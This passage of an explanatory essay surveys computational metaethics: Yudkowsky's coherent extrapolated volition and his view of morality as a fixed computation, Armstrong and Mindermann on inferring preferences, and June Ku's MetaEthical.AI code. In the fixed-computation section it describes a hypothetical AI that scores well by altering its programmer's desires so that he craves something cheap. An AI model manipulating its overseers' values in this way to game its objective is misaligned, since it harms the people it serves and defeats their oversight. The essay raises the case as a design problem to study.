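# Computational metaethics: deriving values from the brain's decision algorithm

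## What it means to write metaethics as an algorithm

Computational metaethics tries to define "right" or "good" in a form that a computer could execute. Its proponents usually start with a description of a person's brain, treat the brain as running a procedure for making decisions, locate the part of that procedure that judges values, and work out what that part would endorse under better conditions. Most of them come from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful AI systems from doing harm, and they have borrowed heavily from academic philosophy.

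### What metaethics is about

Whether slavery is wrong and which general principles explain why it is wrong are both questions in ethics. According to *Meta-ethics*, an entry in the PhilPapers index of philosophical research, metaethics concerns "the ultimate status and grounding of ethics". A metaethicist asks what speakers are doing when they say "slavery is wrong" and what, if anything, would make that sentence true.

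A moral realist thinks that "slavery is wrong" makes a factual claim and that some such claims are true. A non-cognitivist thinks that the sentence expresses a feeling or a stance, and so is neither true nor false. A subjectivist thinks it reports that the speaker disapproves of slavery. If the subjectivist is right, a slave trader who sincerely said "slavery is fine" in 1750 spoke truly, and an abolitionist who answered "slavery is wrong" did not contradict him, because each was describing his own attitude. But most people want to say that the trader was mistaken.

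The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) sorts metaethical views by two questions: whether moral claims purport to report facts, and whether any of them are true. Realists say yes to both. Error theorists agree that moral claims purport to report facts but think they are all false, as claims about phlogiston were. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims purport to report facts. Subjectivism is harder to place because it allows moral claims to be true, but only in virtue of facts about the speaker, and some philosophers reserve "realism" for facts that hold whatever anyone thinks.

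David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" also bears on this project. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, Hume seems to have thought that plain facts entail an evaluative conclusion only when combined with at least one evaluative premise. For example, getting from "she is in pain" to "something bad is happening" requires the premise that pain is bad. A program that reads a brain and outputs what its owner ought to value looks like a step from "is" to "ought", so if Hume is right, its code must contain an evaluative premise.

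### Why AI researchers took the question up

A person told to do the right thing has some idea where to start, but a machine has only what its builders wrote or trained into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that the builders have to supply "an actual computable question" rather than the word "right".

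Programmers could give a machine a list of moral principles. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives two reasons against this. The first is that the people who write the list might be wrong, and a machine that simply follows it gives them no way to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky's later example is the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. The second is that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a machine built on ten commandments would ignore everything that the ten leave out. It might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty.

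Yudkowsky's alternative defines the target indirectly. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, which we find by extrapolating to what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this to all of humanity and to much larger improvements than learning one fact. The AI would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. "Coherent" restricts it to matters on which many people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone would presumably still object to a machine that turned them into paperclips, while pizza toppings would remain a personal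 choice.

Yudkowsky proposed some measures, which he admitted were rough, of how wrong or speculative an extrapolation might be. *Spread* is unpredictability in the result. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with a man who would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he had none. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. An AI that met too much spread and muddle was supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer. Yudkowsky also did not intend CEV to be final. If the procedure showed that people would prefer a different procedure, it would replace itself. He has since described CEV as far too hard a target for anyone's first advanced AI.

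Later writers still compare their proposals with CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it among the early forms of "indirect normativity", which specifies a goal by giving a procedure for finding it, but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticizes CEV as "volitional all the way down", meaning that its standard of correctness is always what people would want. Applying that standard requires solving the entire extrapolation problem, whereas builders can already check an AI's accuracy or competence against the world.

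Lily Frank and Michał Klincewicz argue in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that metaethical debates should inform any attempt to build an AI that makes moral judgments. But Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, still finds the metaethical discussion of AI relatively underdeveloped, and suspects that this is because most of "AI ethics" concerns the ethics of human designers and doesn't address the nature of ethics. Lu is interested in whether a future AI might have an ethics of its own, whereas the computational proposals use a machine to work out what human ethics is.

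### The working vocabulary

Take a woman, Anna, who eats beef most days, would never eat a dog, and holds that one ought to treat like cases alike.

Anna's policy is the full rule for what she does in every situation. For example, she orders the burger at a diner, eats the lentils at her vegetarian sister's table, and walks out of a restaurant that serves dog. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a policy as a function from states of the world to actions. A policy contains no reasons, so an observer who knew Anna's whole policy could predict every order she will ever place and still not know why she places it.

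A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers them. Suppose that for Anna a beef dinner is worth 10, lentils 6 and no dinner 0. If both dishes are certain to be available, only the ranking matters, and she orders the beef. When there is risk, the sizes of the numbers matter too. If there is an even chance that the kitchen will run out of beef and leave her with no dinner, ordering beef is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so she does better with the lentils. Doubling all the numbers, or adding 3 to each, would change none of her choices, so only the relative distances between them matter. Armstrong and Mindermann use a closely related function, the reward function, which assigns a number to each pair of a state and an action.

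A decision algorithm describes an agent as a procedure that turns inputs, beliefs and values into choices. Anna reads "soup of the day", believes that the cook makes the stock from beef bones, likes the taste of beef, and orders the soup. Her policy only pairs each menu with the order she would place, so a vast lookup table could have the same policy without any beliefs or tastes. In *An algorithm with preferences*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes what an agent does (its output), what it is (the algorithm it follows) and what it wants (somebody's interpretation of the other two). To interpret an agent that follows an algorithm *A*, somebody has to rewrite *A* as *B*(*u*), where *u* is a set of values and *B* is a procedure with a slot for those values. More than one choice of *B* and *u* may give back *A*.

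Higher-order values are the standards an agent applies to its own values and ways of deciding, as opposed to its preferences about the world. Anna's taste for beef is a preference about the world, but her view that one ought to treat like cases alike is a higher-order value, since it bears on which preferences she ought to have. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), the philosopher and programmer June Ku distinguishes higher-order decisions about "what to value or how to decide" from first-order decisions about what to do. Her open-source project, MetaEthical.AI, tries to specify the whole route from brains to values in code. Yudkowsky was describing the same distinction when he wrote that we may want things we don't want to want.

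A causal model is a set of variables together with rules for how each depends on its direct causes. Ku takes the notion from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Unlike a record of correlations, a causal model predicts what happens when someone intervenes. Smoke and the noise of a smoke alarm go together, but a causal model of the kitchen predicts that pressing the test button will produce noise without smoke. The difference is large for a brain, because a recording shows only how Anna responded to the menus she has seen, while a causal model also predicts how she would respond to a menu or an argument she will never encounter.

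Last, Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the sequence will reproduce it. The measure makes Occam's razor mathematically precise, so it is appealing as a neutral way to choose among several descriptions of the same brain. But no program can compute it in general, and it depends on the programming language. For any two languages the answers differ by at most a constant, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large.

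### Mental states as causal roles

Attributing beliefs to a brain requires some view about what makes a physical state a belief. The proposals rely on functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. A certain kind of neural activity might fill this role in humans, but a Martian or an android in which something quite different filled it would also be in pain.

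In an early version, which Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, a mind is a machine with a table of instructions. Each instruction has the form "if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O." The output therefore depends on the machine's internal state as well as its input. Similarly, believing that it will rain leads someone to carry an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. The belief is not simply a disposition to carry an umbrella, since someone who likes getting wet may hold it and leave the umbrella at home.

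So desires have to be inferred together with beliefs. Anna's order of soup is evidence that she likes beef if she believes the soup contains beef, and evidence of something else if she believes it is vegetable soup. The philosopher David Lewis concluded that a psychological theory defines all its mental states at once, by their relations to one another, to stimuli and to behaviour. An analyst who reads a brain this way has to fit the entire pattern of relations rather than pick out desires one by one. Even a perfect fit would establish only which states are Anna's desires, not whether they deserve satisfying, because functionalism is a theory of what makes something a desire.

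### From a brain to its values in four steps

Yudkowsky's and Ku's proposals share a four-step outline: model the brain, attribute an algorithm to it, find the evaluative part of that algorithm, and extrapolate. Yudkowsky leaves most of this outline unspecified. In his version, the AI takes a readout of Fred's brain-state, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition.

The model must be causal and detailed enough to predict how Anna's neurons would respond to any input. Ku assumes that such a model exists for both the world and the brains in it, and that computing power is unlimited. These are large assumptions, but they separate the philosophical problem from the problems of neuroscience.

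The model specifies only which cells fire and when, so attributing an algorithm to the brain also requires an implementation map. This is a function that assigns each physical state of the brain to a state of the algorithm so that the two evolve in step. A correct map gives the same result whether one runs the brain for a moment and then translates its state, or translates the state first and then runs the algorithm for a moment. Several maps might pass this test, so Ku also requires, among other things, that the algorithm compress the brain's workings well and portray the person as coherent and rational.

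Once the analyst has the algorithm, the next step is to find the part that judges values. Anna's algorithm contains a liking for beef, a revulsion at eating dogs, and the principle about like cases. The analyst has to decide that the principle governs the other two, rather than being a third preference that competes with them or just a phrase Anna enjoys saying. In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. Fred's mind-state shows that he hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky sides with the belief, arguing that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self. Most readers will agree, but a Fred with less conscience might be just as contemptuous of his earlier scruples, and a brain scan does not obviously settle which Fred to consult. *The Specification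 Trap* (2025) makes a related objection at the level of society, arguing that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, and that people differ over them too.

The next step is extrapolation, which Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* takes in three directions: more knowledge, more arguments, and better self-knowledge and self-control. If Anna learned what biologists know about cattle and dogs, had a year to think, and applied her own standard, she might find no difference that matters and give up beef. She might instead lose her objection to eating dogs, or conclude that the long companionship of dogs and people is a relevant difference and go on as before. All three outcomes meet her principle's demand for consistency. Where she ends up will depend on her other values and possibly on which argument she hears first, which is Yudkowsky's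 spread within one person. To address this, Ku proposes simulating all the possible continuations of a person and combining their values, with more weight on continuations that are likely, that decide better by the person's own higher-order standards, and that remain recognisably the same agent.

Arbital's list of philosophical precursors to extrapolation includes John Rawls and Nelson Goodman's reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit, and the ideal-adviser theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which tie what is good for a person to what a better-informed version of that person would want. On Arbital's account, if a trustworthy AI told you that after some thought you would not want to eat cows, you would have learned something about whether it is right to eat them. This is one place where the argument needs Hume's missing premise,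 because the AI's finding is psychological and bears on right and wrong only for someone who already accepts that "right" refers to what one would endorse on reflection.

### Where the positions divide

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008) and *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky holds that "right" names one particular, enormous computation, which would stay the same even if someone altered the speaker's brain. Ku holds that, given enough idealization, a programmer can already write out every step from brain to values. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to reveal what an agent wants, even with a preference for simple explanations. They hold that someone must also add normative assumptions, which are premises about rationality or real preference that observation cannot supply. Others oppose building any single metaethical theory into an AI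 because the theory may be false.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a brain runs one algorithm or fits many descriptions equally well, whether its internals settle questions that behaviour leaves open, and whether it contains anything like a utility function. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2004 that "Human psychology doesn't run on utility functions". Another dispute is whether a model of a speaker's mind can determine what the speaker's moral words mean. Ku also wrote the code for a computer of unlimited power, so no one will ever run it, and it is fair to ask what anyone can learn from it.

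## The view that morality is a fixed computation

In the summer of 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on metaethics. He wanted to explain why wanting something does not by itself make it right, even though people's ideas of right and wrong come from their brains. An engineering problem led him to his answer, that "right" refers to a fixed computation.

### An AI that does what its programmer wants

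In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose governing principle is "Do what I want." It scores possible futures by how well they satisfy the programmer's desires, and strong desires count for more than weak ones. The programmer weakly wants some good X, which is hard to obtain. He doesn't yet want Y, which is easy to make in bulk. Yudkowsky gives these utilities:

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
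|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

The AI can choose the row as well as the column. If it leaves the programmer alone, it can score at most 20, and will probably score less because X is scarce. If it alters him to crave Y and then makes Y, it scores 60. The alteration would be worth trying even if it usually failed, because a one-in-three chance of scoring 60 is worth as much as a certain 20, assuming a failed attempt scores nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that Y might be iron atoms, since they are very stable, in which case the programmer would end up craving iron in a world that contained little else.

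Yudkowsky then considers the obvious repairs. The builders could make the AI ignore the strength of desires, so that any satisfied desire scores the same. But it would still replace a desire it could satisfy 90 percent of the time with one it could satisfy 99 percent of the time. They could forbid it to change the programmer, but then it couldn't talk to him, because talking to people changes them. If they banned only certain ways of changing him, a superintelligent AI would have a motive to find a way they had missed. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can patch the design.

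This seems too strong. A commenter under the post pointed out that the builders could define the programmer's values by what happened before the AI started running. That would confine the AI to the top row of the table, where a world of iron scores 0 no matter how the programmer has come to feel about it. But like a fixed list of moral principles, this definition would preserve the programmer's mistakes. The builders need a standard that doesn't change when someone tampers with the programmer but still leaves room for him to learn. Yudkowsky thinks the word "right" already refers to such a standard.

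As evidence, he observes that nobody hears about this AI and says "Yay! Go ahead and modify us to strongly want something cheap!" Another commenter was less sure, because ascetics train themselves to want less, and plenty of people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Someone in the thread replied that such people change what they want as a means and leave their ultimate ends alone. That is surely right about the juice, which people would drink for their health, but less clearly right about the ascetic, who may come to think that comfort was never worth having.

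### The two calculators

Yudkowsky thinks the AI is answering the wrong question. An ordinary calculator works out 2 + 3 when someone presses those keys. He asks us to imagine a self-predicting calculator that instead works out what it is going to display. If a bad circuit makes the ordinary calculator show 6, it has made a mistake, because 6 is still not the sum of 2 and 3. The self-predicting calculator can't be wrong, because any number it shows, whether 6 or 400, correctly answers the question of what it will display.

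The "do what I want" AI treats its programmer as a self-predicting calculator. Whatever he ends up wanting becomes the right answer, so the AI can pick an answer that is easy to supply. Yudkowsky thinks that people who wonder what they should do are much more like the ordinary calculator. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud. She asks who will get hurt, what she owes her colleague, and whether the victims can recover their money. If she were only asking "What will I decide?", any decision would answer it correctly. Yudkowsky's own version of the question starts with how to protect his friends and his people from harm and how everyone can have more fun, and he estimates that it includes about a thousand more items.

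The comparison also shows why builders can't simply type the question in. Yudkowsky imagines an ordinary calculator that is clever enough to build an AI but has no access to its own transistors. It can add but can't write down what addition is, so it has to get the AI to examine its circuits, find the question there and answer it. An AI rewarded for answering whatever the calculator asks would do best by rewiring the calculator to ask something easy, just as the earlier AI rewired its programmer to like iron. Yudkowsky admitted that he was still working out parts of the alternative to such a reward.

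### What "should" stands for

*The Meaning of Right* approaches the same view through how a brain might come to label things as right. In this account, the label passes backward from an effect to its causes. For example, if a train is about to hit a child and flipping a switch would stop the train, someone who should save the child should flip the switch. If pressing a button pulls a string that flips the switch, that person should press the button.

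Planning programs work in much the same way. A simple machine for saving children would search forward from its actions and mark every situation it could reach. It would also search backward from situations in which the child lives and mark everything that leads to them. If both searches mark the same situation, the machine has a plan. For this machine, "should" means only "leads to the child living".

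No instrument could detect that property in the button, but the button still either has it or doesn't. Yudkowsky gives the analogy of a person whose brain automatically registers the remainder when it divides a group of objects by five. To this person 17 pebbles would look "two-ish", and so would 12. Unlike electric charge, two-ishness isn't a physical ingredient of the pebbles, but anyone who called the 17 pebbles "three-ish" would be wrong. Rightness, on his account, is a property of this kind with a far longer rule. The human rule covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change the speaker's mind if she heard them. People use this rule without being able to write all of it down.

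Yudkowsky treats "right" as a function with one input, an action, and one particular rule built in. A programmer could instead write a function with two inputs, a person and an action, that looks up the person's rule and applies it to the action. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, the two-input function would look up the rule in his altered brain and output that killing is now right. The one-input function doesn't depend on the state of his brain, so its output would stay the same. The drugged Yudkowsky might well kill people, but something other than morality would be controlling what he did.

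Philosophers call such a word a rigid designator, meaning that it refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "Everest" is rigid, while "the highest mountain on Earth" is not. If geology had gone differently, K2 might have been the highest mountain on Earth, but it would not have been Everest.

The philosopher Richard Chappell applied this idea to Yudkowsky's theory after lukeprog (2011), in *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?*, asked other users of the forum LessWrong to explain it. On Chappell's reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are goods in the outside world. The speaker's desires, or some idealized version of them, explain why the word has that meaning but aren't part of it. If Chappell had a killer's deepest values and said murder was right, he would be speaking a slightly different language in which his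 sentence was true, but murder would still be wrong in our sense of the word.

Yudkowsky uses the same idea to answer G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore observed that for any natural property proposed as the definition of "good", we can sensibly ask whether things with that property are good, and he concluded that the definition must fail. Yudkowsky replies that "right" and "what the big function approves" refer to the same computation, and that the question feels open because nobody can see the computation's contents. Spelled out in full, "Why is happiness good?" would become "Why does happiness match happiness, survival, justice and so on?", which is like asking why 4 = 4. This explains the doubts of someone who can't inspect her own rule, but it doesn't explain as well why someone who could read the entire rule might still wonder whether to follow it.

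### What the word "computation" adds

Yudkowsky wondered whether readers who were unmoved by the word "computation" were thinking of something dull like Microsoft Word. To show what he meant, he described a rectangle of pebbles with 19 along one side and 103 along the other. Someone who has counted the two sides can go home and work out that the rectangle contains 1,957 pebbles, without looking at it again. Moral thinking sometimes also reaches a new conclusion without new observations. A man watches someone whip a slave and sees nothing wrong with it, but at home he imagines himself in the slave's place and concludes that slavery is wrong.

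A short question can also have an answer that no one could work out. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that follows a small table of rules. The machine has six states and two symbols, and he could describe it aloud in ten seconds, but it runs for about 2.5 × 10^2879 steps before it stops. So a person who knew exactly what question "right" stands for might still have no idea of the answer in a particular case.

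Two people who multiply 19 by 103 in separate rooms can expect to get the same answer, even if their calculators have quite different circuits, because both machines perform the same calculation. Yudkowsky thinks that people who reflect separately on a moral question also agree more often than chance would predict, and he takes this as a sign that their brains are computing answers to similar questions. He grants that the resemblance doesn't prove that morality is like multiplication.

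Suppose a cosmic ray strikes one of the calculators and it shows 1959. Every particle in it has obeyed the laws of physics, so the error can't be a physical one. We call it an error because we compare the display with the calculation we took the machine to be performing. If each of a hundred calculators had a 10 percent chance of going wrong, their displays would together be excellent evidence about the product, but they wouldn't define it. Yudkowsky treats moral regret similarly. A man who now thinks he shouldn't have killed people in his youth is saying that he got the answer wrong.

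The computation also needs facts about the world as input. Which wire someone should cut to disarm a bomb depends on the wiring, even if she can't see inside. Or suppose she wants to know how many pebbles are in six equal lines, but someone blindfolds her while she is counting the first line, after she has reached eight. She can tell that the total is even and at least 48, but the exact answer depends on pebbles she hasn't counted. "Fixed" therefore describes the question, and the answer can still change from the red wire today to the green one tomorrow if the wiring changes.

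A commenter found what looks like the weakest point in the comparison between brains and calculators. He could check his calculator by laying out 103 rows of 19 pebbles and counting them, but he could check a moral verdict only against his own brain and other people's. If 90 percent of calculators said 1967 and there were no pebbles, how would he find out that they were wrong? Yudkowsky's account offers no independent check of this kind for morality. *The Meaning of Right* advises examining any suspect part of one's morality with all the rest of it. That can expose a prejudice that conflicts with a person's other values. It is much less likely to expose a distortion that runs through all of them, and it is hard to say how such a distortion in a brain would differ from a part of the moral question itself.

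### Objective but not universal

Yudkowsky regards his theory as objective because whether an action is right doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, including the speaker's. But he doesn't claim that the same computation motivates every mind. In one example, three people find a pie, and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky would tell him that fairness means a third each and has never meant "what everyone thinks is fair". The psychopath may not care, and an AI that wanted only paperclips wouldn't. Yudkowsky argues that there are so many possible kinds of mind that no argument could persuade them all. He is more hopeful about humans because they share most of their psychology, though this leaves open what happens when two people's computations differ.

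Several readers thought this was relativism under another name. Allan Crossman agreed that an action can be objectively good or bad according to one person's set of concerns, but he saw nothing apart from those concerns that could make one set more correct than another. He asked why, if Yudkowsky's morality is Morality_8472, anyone should choose it over Morality_11283. Yudkowsky answered that Crossman had used the word "should", and asked what that word meant if it didn't stand for Morality_8472 or some other particular morality.

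This is a good reply to someone who claims to have no moral starting point. Yudkowsky had once been close to that position himself, and he later wished he could have asked his younger self how he knew that morality didn't consist of doing whatever Emperor Ming says. Anyone who rejects that rule already knows something about morality. But Crossman's position was different. He suspected that morality might have an objective foundation even though a paperclip maximizer could never be persuaded of it. Yudkowsky's theory provides only a human standard, which the paperclip maximizer fails to meet but isn't mistaken about. He sees no need for a standard that it would be mistaken about, because even if a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness, people would still have to decide whether to obey it.

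The argument resumed in 2011, when lukeprog worried that rigid designation was a kind of trick, because moral words still sound absolute after the theory has removed the basis for it. Chappell complained that an agent could know that his own fundamental values were right simply from how the word "right" gets its meaning, and he found such infallibility implausible. A user called komponisto replied that people have poor insight into their own values and so can still be mistaken about what is right. This allows for plenty of everyday moral error, but Chappell's main point still holds, because on this view a person's deepest values, whatever they turn out to be, can't be wrong.

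komponisto also argued that nothing more objective was possible, because information about morality exists only in the minds of complex agents. Chappell answered that this was no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to error theory, which counts all moral claims as false. He seems to be right about this. If ordinary moral talk does claim authority over every possible mind, then komponisto's premise supports the error theorist at least as well as it supports Yudkowsky.

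### Toby Ord's questions

The philosopher Toby Ord had tried to summarize the theory in one sentence: "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed, both about the facts and about the best philosophical arguments. Yudkowsky wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* to explain why this was wrong. Full information needn't remove a craving caused by the pill, so on Ord's summary the man who took it may well be someone who should kill. The two accounts also differ in subject, since Ord's is about what the speaker would do, while Yudkowsky's is about whether people are safe and happy.

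Ord was glad that Yudkowsky had rejected the summary, because he thought the position it described was false. But he wanted to know what a given person's question was. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure equally, and no other arguments would lead her to value anything else. Ord asked whether her question is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present value and her responsiveness to those arguments, so extrapolating from it may well give everyone's pleasure. He took the ordinary word "should" to refer to the extrapolated result.

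Yudkowsky therefore reaches the same conclusion about Mary as the summary he had rejected, and the two accounts differ less than his post suggests. If we read Ord's fully informed person as an improved version of the speaker as she actually is, before anyone slips her a pill, the accounts will often agree about what she should do but still disagree about why. On Yudkowsky's account, Mary should promote everyone's pleasure because of what it does for everyone. The fact that she would come to want this only helps to explain what her word "should" refers to.

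Ord also asked whether two good changes in a person's values could add up to a bad one. She might approve today of the values she will hold next year, and next year approve of those she will hold the year after, but today she would condemn that final set. Yudkowsky replied, "That's progress", and added that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of modern civilization. He counts a change as progress if it comes from something in the person's starting question, and as harm if it comes from a force she would have rejected, such as a hostile AI that reprograms her.

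Robin Hanson, the economist who founded the blog, pressed him on how to tell these apart. Yudkowsky said that learning a fact is an approved influence on a person's values and that taking a drug is not. He would not define the approved influences as "all relevant arguments", because deciding which arguments are relevant requires the same distinction. Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky would also distrust an AI that changed his mind using only true facts. Yudkowsky agreed that for an AI, choosing the extrapolation was itself a moral judgment, which someone has to make with the values they already have. He insisted only that the definition not be circular, because a program that defines the extrapolated values as whatever a person with those values would choose will either run forever or output anything at all. He also conceded that the order in which people heard the arguments might affect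 their conclusions.

In a later thread, Ord asked for a biconditional, a statement of the form "a person judges that someone should do something if and only if" certain natural facts hold. This would let other people apply the theory to new cases and try to refute it. Yudkowsky replied that he found mainstream philosophy too vague for AI purposes, that he didn't want to present ideas as mathematics before that was justified, and that Ord should say where he wanted more precision.

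Another reader suggested that when X judges that Y should do Z, X is judging that Z solves a certain problem, where "the problem" refers rigidly to whatever is defined by the machinery that X and Y both use to judge what is desirable. Ord replied with the example of a psychopathic murderer who will never accept that he shouldn't kill. People who know this still judge that he shouldn't kill, and they are hardly asserting that he shares their framework. Ord also couldn't see how an act such as saying "no" answers a list of questions about saving people and having fun. The act may help with some items and hurt with others, and he didn't see what decides how much each item counts.

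The psychopath is a serious problem for the reader's formula, but not for Yudkowsky's one-input function, which contains only the judge's own standard. The question about weights is harder to avoid. Without weights, the list doesn't settle any case in which two goods conflict, which is when people most need a moral theory. Yudkowsky's theory can only leave the weights in the brain, along with everything else that nobody can write down, so it depends heavily on there being a fact about which computation a brain performs.

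### Which computation?

Chappell had already questioned this in 2008. He argued that the physical facts about a brain do not come close to determining which idealized computation it performs, because the answer depends on how someone abstracts and idealizes. The only solution he saw was to suppose that there are brute facts about which idealizations are correct.

The calculator that shows 1959 might be a damaged multiplier, or an undamaged machine for some other function that gives 1959 for this pair of numbers. We can ask a real calculator's manufacturer which it is. Brains have no manufacturer to ask, because they were shaped by natural selection, which favored the spread of genes and was not aimed at answering a moral question. A doctor might care less about her patients at the end of a long shift. An analyst who treats her fatigue as interference will extract a different morality from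 her brain than one who treats it as part of the mechanism, even though both can predict everything she does.

One commenter replied that the relevant computation is the one the brain carries out when a person tries to work out what to do. Chappell said that this did not settle the question, because the same physical process still fits many descriptions. Another commenter suggested a test. A person who is miscalculating will correct himself when shown the mistake, whereas a person with a different morality will not. Chappell answered that the same person might be open to correction in several directions, and might then hold on to whichever conclusion he reached, whatever anyone told him afterwards. The test cannot determine which of those conclusions was his true morality all along. It also seems to make stubborn error impossible, since a person who held inconsistent moral beliefs and ignored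 every argument would count as computing his own morality perfectly.

A more relaxed reply was that physical facts never fully determine which computation a system performs, but engineers manage anyway, building bridges that stand without a perfect model of the universe. But an engineer knows what a bridge is for and can see when it has fallen down. Someone who extracted the wrong morality from a brain would need a separate standard to detect the error, and on Yudkowsky's theory the morality in the brain was supposed to be the standard.

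So Yudkowsky's theory needs an account of what makes one description of a brain better than another, which his 2008 posts don't provide. Ku tries to provide one by combining David Chalmers's theory of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which interprets a system by treating it as a rational agent.

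## How MetaEthical.AI attributes a decision algorithm to a brain

Chappell objected that the physics of a brain does not determine which computation the brain performs. Many algorithms might describe Anna's brain. In MetaEthical.AI, Ku addresses this by setting conditions that any acceptable description must meet and criteria for comparing the descriptions that meet them. The program then selects the best one.

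### A philosophical theory written as source code

Ku announced the project in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) and summed it up as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. No computer could run it, but it defines exactly what real systems approximate. "Friendliness" is Yudkowsky's old term for an AI being good for people. The phrase suggests a similar ideal for an AI's goals.

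Ku already had a reductionist metaethics, which explains moral facts in terms of natural facts, before Yudkowsky and others began writing about AI safety. Their work gave the theory a new purpose. If machines might soon become more intelligent than people without becoming more ethical, and if any hand-written list of values would leave out something important, then somebody had to make metaethics precise enough for a computer. Ku adds that readers can ignore the AI safety motivation and treat the code as another notation for the kind of theory that philosophers sometimes write in mathematical logic.

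Ku wrote the specification in setlX, a little-known programming language whose basic objects are the sets of set theory. Ku had long experience of programming but little of writing formal mathematics, and setlX could express much the same content while providing a compiler to catch errors and a console for trying out functions. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* includes an apology for not having "at least written it in English". An English outline of about 4,800 words followed later that year, and Ku published its top levels in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* before a discussion with the university's working group on AI and philosophy. In April 2021 Ku posted *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, which concentrates on the intuitions behind the design.

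All these versions assume unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. Ku tends to imagine an oracle that has the model, but thinks that whole brain emulations (detailed simulations of particular people's brains) would probably work too. The initial version also assumes that the world's ontology, meaning the things and properties the model describes, has already been settled.

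A commenter on the 2021 talk suggested that an AI could instead infer preferences from many kinds of data about people, without reading them off a brain. Ku did not object to this as an engineering approach, and said that a scaled-down version of the system would make its best guess from whatever evidence it could get. But it would still need an accurate concept of what it was guessing at. This is a fair reason to begin with an ideal case, but it makes getting the definition right very important, because if the definition is mistaken, a better approximation to it will reproduce the mistake more closely.

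### What goes in and what comes out

The main function in the code, `metaethical_ai_u`, takes a world and a set of brains as inputs. The world and each brain are *causal Markov models*. "Markov" means that the system's present state is enough to work out the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states. For a brain, the rule that leads from each state to the next is the *causal transition function*.

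Ku uses these models because they are a convenient way to generate causal models in Pearl's sense. To get a causal model from a Markov model, a programmer can make a copy of every variable for every moment and let each copy depend on the copies from the moment before. The programmer can then force one of Anna's neurons to fire at noon in the model and calculate the effects.

A function called `implemented_by` then pairs each brain with a decision algorithm. Formally the algorithm is a tuple, an ordered list of components, in the way that a position on a map is a latitude followed by a longitude. It describes the brain through credences and preferences instead of bare causal states. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Ku's descriptions mention the following ingredients:

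| Ingredient | What it might be in Anna's case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The sight of the menu, the sound of the waiter's voice |
| Credences | 0.9 that the soup contains beef stock |
| Represented causal models | Her picture of how smoke sets off the kitchen alarm |
| First-order utility function | Beef 10, lentils 6, no dinner 0 |
| Higher-order utility functions | How much it matters to her to treat like cases alike |
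| First-order outputs | Ordering the soup |
| Higher-order outputs | Deciding to stop valuing beef |

The algorithm also needs a rule that determines what follows each decision state. A decision state is the setting of everything inside the algorithm at a given moment, such as Anna's credences and preferences.

At this stage the program has found only what Ku calls the syntax of Anna's thoughts, which is to say which of her states work as beliefs and desires and how they combine. A second stage determines what those states are about, starting from sense data and building more complicated contents from them.

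### Two routes to one result

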